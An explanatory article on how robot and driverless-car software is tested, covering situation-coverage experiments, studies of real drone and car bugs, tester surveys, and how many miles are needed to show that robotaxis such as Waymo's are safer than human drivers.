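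The experiment used seven faults from a set of 20 that could be switched on or off. Two slightly misplaced the points that the car steers towards. Three weakened its detection of road markings by halving the range, resolution or arc of the scan. The other two affected overtaking. One stopped the car from turning towards its next point, and the other made it check for obstacles only in the direction it was already heading, not where it was about to go.

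To measure coverage, they described each map by the target's distances from the junction before it, the nearest obstacle, and the car's start. Dividing each distance into six levels gave 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 kinds of map.

The coverage-guided method generated 20,000 random maps and ran only the first of each kind. The random method ran every map it generated and had the same amount of computing time. Hawkins and Alexander ran each map seven times, once with each fault, and repeated the whole experiment five times.

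| | Coverage-guided maps | Random maps |
|---|---|---|
| Maps run, on average | About 170 | 218 |
| Share of the 216 kinds covered | 80% | 36% |
| Planted faults found | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Maps that revealed all seven faults | About 27% | About 20% |
| Faults revealed per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |

The guided maps reached more than twice the coverage of the random maps and detected about half a fault more per map. That gain slightly overstates the method's advantage, because the random maps were quicker to run and there were more of them. Multiplying the number of maps by faults per map gives about 980 detections for the random maps and 860 for the guided ones.

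Hawkins and Alexander also varied the effort, so that coverage ranged from about 38 to 68 per cent, and checked whether higher coverage went with more faults found. The relationship was weak (r² = 0.17), so coverage accounted for only about a sixth of the variation in faults found.

### Faults that were too easy to find

The researchers had hoped for a better result and investigated why they didn't get one. Their main explanation is that the car drove poorly even without planted faults. About a third of the fault-free runs included at least one accident. They had left out 13 of their 20 faults because they could not have detected them reliably among the car's own errors. If a planted fault's code ran and the car then crashed for some other reason, they still counted the fault as found.

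This makes the "7 of 7" almost meaningless. Even if a planted fault did no harm, each map on which its code ran would still have about a one-in-three chance of an accident, which would count as a detection. The chance of no detections after 20 such maps would be (2/3)²⁰, or about one in 3,300, and both methods ran far more than 20 maps.

The slight advantage in faults per map could also come mostly from longer routes rather than variety. One of the three distances was the length of the route, so the guided method had to include long routes. A longer drive leaves more time for any kind of accident and makes overtaking more likely. The two overtaking faults turned up 16 percentage points more often in the guided runs, while the other faults turned up 3 to 6 points more often. A tester could get the same benefit by asking for longer drives.

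Hawkins and Alexander admit they chose the three distances mainly because they were easy to program. None describes how the other cars drive, so the experiment provides no evidence about testing against traffic that reacts.

They conclude that situation coverage probably has no significant benefit for simple research software, but is likely to be valuable for more complex and mature software, where the remaining faults need several conditions at once. They have not tested the claim about complex software, and whether it holds depends on the choice of categories. Suppose a fault shows up on one random map in 1,000. A random set of 218 maps has about a 20 per cent chance of including such a map. If those maps make up one of the 216 kinds, the guided method will almost certainly run one, because it checks 20,000 candidates and keeps an example of every kind it finds. But if the fault is unrelated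 to the three distances, the guided method's 170 maps have only about a 16 per cent chance of including such a map, slightly worse than random testing.

### A junction and a mine

Zaid Tahir and Rob Alexander ran a similar experiment in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and random tests revealed more failures than coverage-guided ones. Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, suspected that Tahir's planted faults had been too easy to find because they were too crude, so they repeated the experiment with milder ones.

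In both versions a car with one camera meets another vehicle at a junction in varying weather, and brakes if a neural network detects the vehicle close ahead. Normally the software accepts a detection when the network is at least 70 per cent confident. One fault raised this threshold to 95 per cent in Tahir's version and 80 in Proma and Alexander's. Another cut the distance at which the car brakes from 2.5 metres to 1 metre in Tahir's version and 1.5 in theirs. The last fault narrowed the part of the picture in which a vehicle counts as in the way. The coverage-guided generator favoured whichever weather and junction settings it had used least.

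Random tests again did as well as the guided tests or better. The guided tests logged 27 failures with the milder braking fault, fewer than with no fault. A car that brakes later should not be safer, so the noise was probably larger than the fault's effect. Proma and Alexander think the car's simple software and single camera may be the cause.

Their measure may also favour random testing, because they counted failures rather than distinct faults. Suppose one arrangement of rain and traffic nearly always causes a crash. A random generator that happens to repeat it will record many failures, while one that spreads its tests evenly will record only a few, even though both have found the same problem.

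After its work on roads, the York group studied a drone surveying a mine. *SCALOFT* (Proma, Hodge and Alexander, 2025) defines 32 situations from five yes/no factors: whether the route turns a corner, whether something blocks it, whether it passes near a wall, whether the mine is dark and whether a person is present. The drone had to avoid collisions and slow down near people.

The researchers planted three faults, which they chose with a method from industrial safety that uses prompt words such as "late" and "more" to suggest what could go wrong. The first delayed the detection of people by three seconds, and the drone failed to slow down. The second reported a false collision every 20 seconds, and the drone hit a wall. The third loosened the check for whether the drone had reached a point on its route, and the drone went the wrong way and crashed. The tests detected all three faults, but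 the researchers did not compare them with random tests. A false alarm every 20 seconds would probably disturb almost any flight, so detecting it is weak evidence for the value of covering 32 situations.

The more interesting failure occurred without a planted fault. In total darkness, the drone flew a short way, turned a corner and hit a bar. Proma and colleagues found this problem because they had put darkness on the list of conditions to test. This is a modest success, since most people would think of testing a mine drone in the dark.

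Alexander helped propose situation coverage and is an author of all four studies, so their disappointing results are more believable than they would be from a rival. But the results all come from small research systems, and nobody in this group has yet run the comparison on software that has only difficult faults left.

### 228 bugs in a drone autopilot

Planted faults may not resemble the ones programmers make. Timperley, Afzal and colleagues (2018), in *Crashing simulated planes is cheap*, studied real bugs from ArduPilot, open-source autopilot software that then ran on more than a million drones, model planes, ground vehicles and submarines. They searched the project's 29,081 recorded changes for descriptions containing "bug" or "fix", filtered out irrelevant ones such as changes to documentation, and read the remaining 333, of which 228 were bug fixes. For each, they worked out what it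 would take to trigger the bug.

They had expected most of the bugs to be hard to reproduce in a simulator. The counts below overlap, because one bug can need several conditions.

| What the bug needed in order to appear | Bugs out of 228 |
|---|---|
| Particular settings, chosen when building or running the software | 81 |
| Particular surroundings, such as wind, obstacles or a person | 22 |
| Several events at the same time | 13 |
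| Physical hardware | 10 |

Most of the bugs (184) appeared in normal operation rather than during start-up, tuning or recovery from a failure. The typical fix changed a few lines in a single file.

Some of the bugs were very simple. If an operator told a drone to arm its motors when they were already armed, the drone could not arm them again once they were disarmed. Four commands in a row reveal this bug, and the simulation doesn't need wind, hills or passers-by. In another case, a programmer had left out one line, so a command to release the parachute also started a motor test.

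Only about one bug in ten depended on the robot's surroundings, even counting those that involved unreliable sensors. This is the best evidence that the variety of the outside world is not what makes most robot bugs hard to find. Timperley and colleagues also cite an analysis of 520 faults in the onboard software of 14 NASA missions, where 61 per cent did not need complex conditions to appear, such as particular timing, sequences or interactions with the environment.

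Still, ArduPilot's task is easier than a robotaxi's. It mostly flies to places people specify, and the researchers warn that its control loop is relatively simple.

The 81 bugs that depended on settings show a need for varied tests, but this variety is easier to manage than everything that might happen on a street, because ArduPilot's developers chose the settings and can list them. A method that covers combinations of factors, like the one NIST recommends, suits this problem well.

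### Later bug studies

Studies of driverless cars partly agree. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) summarises an analysis of 235 bugs in OpenPilot, driver-assistance software that people install in many models of car. The largest group, 31 per cent, involved the connection to particular models, followed by planning and control with 26 per cent. Here too, much of the variety that caused trouble was in the equipment. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) sorted 1,331 fixes in two open-source driving programs, Apollo and Autoware. The most common fixes were to path planning, the flow of data and "if" statements. An "if" statement makes the software do something only under a stated condition, so some of those fixes may deal with situations that a programmer forgot, but the pattern of a fix doesn't show what prompted it.

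*Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) describes a study of 569 issues in ArduPilot and PX4, two open-source drone autopilots. The study sorted the bugs into eight types, such as wrong limits on a setting, misused formulas and faulty initialisation. All eight are mistakes in the software or in how it fits the hardware.

*Avis* (2021) also examined reported bugs in ArduPilot and PX4, and found that sensor-handling bugs made up 20 per cent of all the bugs but 40 per cent of those that caused a crash. A sensor bug was about 2.7 times as likely to cause a crash as any other reported bug. Most of the other bugs were logic errors, and 90 per cent of those had no obvious symptoms. The developers checked the code for sensor failures piece by piece, but not thoroughly in different environments. ispace's discarded rangefinder readings were a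 similar failure.

Counting bugs can understate how much a robot's surroundings matter to safety. But Timperley and colleagues cite evidence against this from a study of non-robotic programs, which found no link between how complicated a bug's trigger was and how severe the developers judged the bug to be.

*DriveFuzz* (2022) describes a tool that looks for bugs by repeatedly altering simulated driving scenes. It found 17 bugs in Autoware and 13 in a simpler driving program, and only two of them depended on a particular place on the map. Any vehicle or pedestrian approaching the car from behind or from the side was enough to trigger four of them. These conditions are simple, but a test on an empty road would not include them. One apparent Autoware failure was actually a fault in the simulator, CARLA, which had not applied the steering commands properly.

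*An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (2025) looked only at bugs in how the parts of a robot work with each other and with the outside world. (ROS is a widely used set of tools for connecting robot programs.) The 121 bugs it analysed in detail included problems with settings and timing between programs, with hardware devices, and with changing surroundings. Together, these studies seem to show that robot bugs involve both ordinary software problems and the outside world.

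### What testers complain about

Developers and researchers tend to talk about the outside world when asked what makes testing hard. For *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), Liao, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 100 people who test driving software, 59 of them from research institutes. In answers to follow-up questions, 59 per cent mentioned too little variety in corner cases (rare or extreme driving situations), such as a black animal crossing in front of a fast car at night in heavy fog. The gap between simulators and real roads came up in 51 per cent of the answers, and the lack of thorough criteria for judging tests in 30 per cent.

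These percentages fit a total of 73 answers, but the paper reports 27 participants in the follow-up. Either some people gave several answers or one of the numbers is wrong. The questions also invited complaints, since many asked people to describe the shortcomings of their current methods. Only 13 per cent of the participants had disagreed that their testing meets their requirements.

In *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems*, Song, Engström and Runeson (2021) reviewed 45 papers, held a focus group of eight people and interviewed five people from industry. Among the difficulties of testing, they list unpredictable surroundings first, followed by the complexity of the systems, the cost of collecting and labelling data, and the lack of standards. One interviewee had trouble getting data from other organisations because of disputes over who owned it. Most testing effort still went into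 conventional methods, such as testing each part of the program separately, although some of the papers describe these methods as inadequate for autonomous systems.

In their review, Chur and colleagues make several of the same complaints and add that robot tests are hard to repeat. Small hardware differences can make two copies of the same robot behave differently, and a simulator can give different results on different computers. A team can run only a few physical tests a day, and running many simulated ones takes a lot of computing power.

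But the review suggests that researchers neglect simpler tests. It found three papers on unit tests, which check one small piece of a program, and seven on integration tests, which check whether the pieces work together. Most of the literature is about testing the whole robot late in development, when it is harder to tell which part caused a failure. The review found no papers on boundary value analysis, in which a tester tries values just inside and just outside the allowed range. This is the standard way to catch a wrong limit on a setting, and wrong limits are one of the eight types of bug in the study of 569 drone issues.

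### Saying what the robot should have done

Timperley and colleagues built a tool that sends a simulated drone a series of commands and checks the result of each one. For example, the test fails if the drone isn't armed within a certain time after the "arm" command. This works because everybody agrees on what should happen, but there is no such agreement on when a car should join a busy road or how hard it may make the driver behind brake.

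Even in a simulated town, someone has to decide what counts as an accident. Hawkins and Alexander's simulator detects four kinds, one of which is crossing into the other lane "without justification". Overtaking a parked car is a justification, but somebody had to write a rule for it, and a stricter or looser rule could have changed the number of accidents recorded in any run.

A car can also score well on a simple measure while driving badly. A tester in Liao and colleagues' survey pointed out that a car may have few collisions because it brakes hard all the time, which annoys its passengers and can cause the car behind to run into it. Song and colleagues report that the industry has no agreed rule for deciding whether a test passes or how much to retest when developers change the software halfway through.

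Testers who don't know the correct result of a run can still find faults by comparing two runs, which software engineers call metamorphic testing. A tester may not know the shortest route through a cluttered warehouse, but the shortest route from A to B should be as long as the one from B to A if nothing is one-way. If a path planner returns 40 metres in one direction and 55 in the other, at least one answer is wrong. A car should also not approach a pedestrian crossing faster in fog than in clear weather.

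This test catches inconsistency, so software that makes the same mistake both times will pass. For example, mirroring the street won't reveal that a car ignores cyclists, because the car will ignore them on both the left and the right.

Timperley and colleagues suggest that a program could learn the rules from many recorded runs and flag unusual runs for a person to check. That would save a lot of work, but the program would not flag a mistake that the robot makes every time, because the mistake would be part of the usual pattern.

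### Why the records and the complaints differ

The bug records suggest that most bugs are simple, but testers may still be right to worry about rare situations, because the records contain only bugs that somebody has found and fixed. Timperley and colleagues accept that simple bugs may dominate their data because such bugs are easier for users to report and for developers to fix.

Bug records can greatly overstate the share of simple faults in a program. Suppose a new drone program has 100 simple faults that each show up in one flight in ten, and another 100 that need an odd combination of wind, terrain and timing and each show up in one flight in 10,000. After 1,000 flights, the developers will have seen all the simple faults and about ten of the rare ones. Simple faults will make up 91 per cent of their record, although the program started with equal numbers of each, and the 90 or so faults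 left will all be rare.

This would produce a record much like ArduPilot's, with its 22 bugs in 228. But so would a program that never had many rare faults, and nobody can tell from the record which of the two produced it.

The way researchers compile the records removes more of the rare faults. Timperley and colleagues kept only changes described as bugs or fixes and discarded those that added to what the software could do. If a programmer changed a driverless car's software to handle over-wide lorries, they would probably describe the change as "add support for wide vehicles", and a search like this would miss it. *An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs* (2025) used only bug reports that met a test of reproducibility. That is sensible, but a failure that depended on how a passer-by moved is one of the hardest to reproduce. A bug report also requires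 someone to notice that the robot did something wrong, which is easy when a drone fails to arm and much harder when a car is a little too slow to merge.

Immature software also fails in ordinary conditions first. In Hawkins and Alexander's town the car had accidents in a third of its runs with nothing unusual going on, so its programmers had plenty to fix before the choice of map mattered much. The NASA figures fit this explanation too. Almost 40 per cent of the faults in the mission software needed complex conditions to appear, and engineers probably test spacecraft software more thoroughly than volunteers test a hobby drone.

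The study of non-robotic programs that Timperley and colleagues cite found that simple bugs' share of new reports stayed the same as a program got older. That share should fall if simple bugs are removed first. It probably doesn't because developers keep adding code, which brings new simple bugs. A robot maker that updates its software every few weeks may therefore never reach the point where only the hard faults remain, and would need the simple tests of commands, settings and limits for as long as it keeps changing the program.

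Timperley and colleagues published nearly all their bugs in a form that anyone can run, so someone could repeat the York comparison on real faults. But about 90 per cent of those bugs appear in any surroundings, so varying the surroundings could make little difference to the result. A fair trial would need faults that ordinary testing had missed, described in enough detail to recreate. Companies that run large fleets have such cases but publish few details, as with Waymo's closed freeway lanes.

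## How many miles it takes to show that a driverless car is safe

Counting crashes on real roads avoids some of the problems of testing. Nobody has to list the situations a car might meet or decide how it should handle each one, because the road supplies the situations and a serious crash is easy to recognise. The drawback is the distance required. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel and concluded that test driving alone could not prove them safe before release.

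### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet's true death rate is r per mile. The chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − r, and the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−rn) when r is tiny. If that chance is below 5 per cent, a fleet with no deaths would have had to be very lucky, so a statistician can rule out r with 95 per cent confidence. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the highest rate that remains possible is

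r = 3 ÷ n

The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that this would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. If there were one death, the upper limit on the fleet's death rate would rise from 3 ÷ n to 4.7 ÷ n, where n is the number of miles driven, and the fleet would need about 435 million miles.

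It takes much longer to show a small improvement. If the cars really cause 20 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet needs to drive 11 billion miles for an 80 per cent chance of showing that they are safer. That would take their 100 cars more than 500 years. For a 5 per cent improvement, the fleet would need to drive 215 billion miles.

Big improvements take far fewer miles to prove. A fleet with 80 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers would have an 87 per cent chance of proving itself safer within 578 million miles, over which it could have up to two deaths and still pass. Improvements in more frequent outcomes also take fewer miles to prove. Human drivers have about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a fleet could prove a 20 per cent reduction in injuries in 161 million miles.

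### What Waymo's miles have settled

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's self-driving fleet, which became Waymo, had 55 cars. By the end of 2025, Waymo's cars were driving over 4 million miles a week, enough to cover 275 million miles in about 16 months. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, and compares its crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences it publishes.

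| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | About 183 | About 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 80 | About 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 | 95% |

Chance cannot explain differences this large. Even for serious injuries, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would almost never have only three crashes when 58 were expected.

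Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to compare its cars with human drivers on deaths alone. In the cities covered by Teoh and colleagues' study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), human drivers on surface streets were involved in one fatal crash per 45 million miles. At that rate, about six would be expected in Waymo's 271 million miles, but a fleet as dangerous as those drivers would still have a 6 per cent chance of being involved in two or fewer. Waymo's cars have been involved in at least one fatal crash. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the path of another car and died, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026).

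Dividing the miles by place or type of crash also leaves few in each category. Waymo reports a 100 per cent reduction in serious-injury crashes around Atlanta, but human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.9 such crashes over the 8.6 million miles it drove there, and a fleet no better than them would have none about 15 per cent of the time. Waymo had nine head-on collisions that set off an airbag where 13 were expected, a difference that could easily be chance. It leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has driven too few miles on them.

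Other companies' safety is much harder to judge because they do not publish usable figures for both miles and crashes. Baidu's Apollo Go has announced over 118 million driverless miles, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data, according to Understanding AI. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all companies that report to US regulators. Driverless cars had a much smaller share of single-vehicle crashes and of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path. This shows which types of crash are relatively less common for driverless cars, but not whether they crash less often overall.

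### Disputes about the comparison

Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, is sceptical, and The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* takes the opposite view. Gizmodo's summary of the sceptics' case includes the complaint that much of the data comes from Waymo. The law requires Waymo to report its crashes to federal regulators, and Teoh and colleagues decided independently which crashes to count in their comparison of 50 million Waymo miles. But they relied on Waymo for the mileage, and the companies wrote the crash descriptions, which may be slanted. Jang had an AI model read the descriptions. Of the 26 crashes in which the damage showed that the automated car had done the hitting, the model reached the same conclusion in only seven.

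The choice of human benchmark matters even more. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's correction for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, without which its figure would be about 4.6. Waymo also gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most, whereas Teoh and colleagues averaged over an urban area that includes Oakland. Both choices are defensible. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 90 per cent below the first benchmark and 47 per cent below the second, so the direction of the difference is much more certain than its size.

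Empty driverless cars lower the injury figures because they have no occupants to hurt. Jang found that someone was hurt in 28 per cent of the driverless crashes examined, compared with 66 per cent of crashes of human-driven cars. The figure was 44 per cent for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars explain about 42 per cent of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes in which they deployed fell by as much as injury crashes.

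Critics can also object that the average human driver is a low bar, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers is hard to calculate because nobody records how many miles they drive. It points to a study of insurance claims, which the reinsurer Swiss Re did with Waymo, that used newer cars as the benchmark. Waymo still had 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles. Teoh and colleagues think the average driver is a useful benchmark, but add that beating it does not make a fleet "safe".

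The comparison also misses some of the harm a badly placed car can do. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that was not approved for freeways onto US Route 101 in San Francisco, where it stopped in a lane with no shoulder. Just over two minutes later an SUV tried to drive round it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo counts only crashes in which something touches its car, so it would leave this one out even if it included freeways. Police records of human crashes also leave out vehicles that nobody touched, so the rule is fair to both sides. But stopping in the wrong place seems to be Waymo's typical mistake. Understanding AI reviewed 78 serious crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that other drivers had caused most of them, 48 by running into a Waymo from behind. Where Waymo seemed partly responsible,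 its car had usually stopped in a bad place or for too long.

Cars that drive into closed freeway lanes or block an ambulance do not affect these figures either, unless somebody crashes.

### A thousand rare situations

Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of rare situation, and a car meets each kind once in a billion miles on average. A fleet then meets a rare situation about once every million miles, or about 100 times in 100 million miles. The chance that it has met any particular kind by then is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5 per cent, so it has met only about 95 of the 1,000 kinds. After 271 million miles it has met about 240. By the same rule of three, it would need three billion miles to meet 95 per cent of them, which would take about 14 years at 4 million miles a week.

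Suppose that the car crashes in 100 of the 1,000 kinds and handles the rest. It then crashes about once every 10 million miles. After 100 million miles, the engineers have ten crashes to study, nearly all of different kinds. Even if they fix every one perfectly, about 90 of the 100 kinds still cause crashes, and the crash rate falls by only a tenth.

The same crash count could arise in a different way. Suppose there are only ten kinds of situation, each met once in 10 million miles, and the car crashes in one of them. It would still crash once every 10 million miles, but a single fix would remove the problem for good. Engineers can't distinguish the two cases from mileage statistics, but they can by checking whether each new crash resembles an earlier one.

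Still, a fleet does not have to meet every kind of situation to be safe. Waymo equates 220 million miles with more than 250 human lifetimes of driving, or a little under 900,000 miles each. An ordinary driver would therefore meet about one of the 1,000 kinds in a lifetime, and usually handles it without practice. The crash rate already reflects how well the software handles situations that are new to it, as long as future miles are like past ones.

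### When old miles count for less

Waymo's software changes, but the company's comparison pools the miles from all versions because dividing them would leave too few for each. If Waymo replaced the software every month, each version would drive about 17 million miles. If nobody died in those miles, the rule of three would show only that the version's death rate was below about 17 per 100 million miles, roughly 16 times the US figure. The earlier miles are still relevant to a new version because most of the program stays the same. But they count in full only if the change made nothing worse, which is what the company needs to find out. Waymo says it relies on separate checks before each release for this.

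There is a similar gap in the evidence for new roads and weather. The cities in Waymo's comparison get hardly any snow, so its 271 million miles provide almost no evidence about driving on it. If a larger fleet drove 5 per cent of its miles on snow and crashed there 20 times as often as elsewhere, its overall crash rate would nearly double. Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to places Waymo enters later.

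Other road users can also change their behavior as they get used to driverless cars, and earlier test miles then no longer reflect current traffic. The human safety record that the cars are compared with changes too. US road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and Kalra and Paddock expected human driving to keep changing.

In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but the federal data are too poor to continuously monitor a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues read crash descriptions by hand, which is too slow to warn anyone that last month's software update was a mistake.

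### Ways to need fewer miles

Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that nobody knew anything about the car before it drove. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, describes a way to calculate how much safe driving adds to the confidence engineers already have. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they think it 90 per cent likely that the car's death rate is a tenth of the human rate, and 10 per cent likely that it is three times the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, their confidence in the lower rate rises to over 99 per cent. If they had started at 50 per cent, it would rise to about 95. The result depends heavily on the starting figure, which has to come from the same tests whose limits the miles were meant to make up for.

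Engineers can also rerun known fatal crashes in simulation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These reconstructions provide some evidence about deaths without waiting for any to happen, but they cover crashes that people get into, which may differ from those that software causes.

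A third method is to make dangerous encounters more common in the simulator and correct the crash rate afterwards. Suppose one driver in 10,000 cuts in dangerously. The simulator raises this to one in ten and counts each resulting crash as a thousandth of a crash. If 2,000 encounters produce 200 dangerous cut-ins and ten crashes, the estimated rate is 0.01 crashes in 2,000 encounters, or five per million. An ordinary simulation would need about two million encounters to produce ten crashes.

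In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2023) trained simulated drivers to behave normally most of the time and make a dangerous move when it was most likely to matter. They then tested a real automated car on a track with these simulated vehicles around it. They report that the method estimates crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. At the lower figure, a test that needed 11 billion miles would need 11 million.

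The correction is accurate only if the traffic model correctly estimates how often real people do dangerous things. If one driver in 2,000 cuts in dangerously, rather than the one in 10,000 that the model assumes, the true rate in the example is 25 crashes per million encounters, but the simulator's estimate will still be five, and running it for longer will not help. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou, Feng and colleagues, 2023), from the same research group, describes a traffic model trained to reproduce how often real vehicles crash and nearly crash, as well as how they normally drive. This training requires good records of crashes at the place being modelled, and it does not help with situations that the model leaves out. If the model has no lorries carrying houses, for example, the simulator cannot test how the car reacts to one, however much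 it increases the frequency of other rare events.
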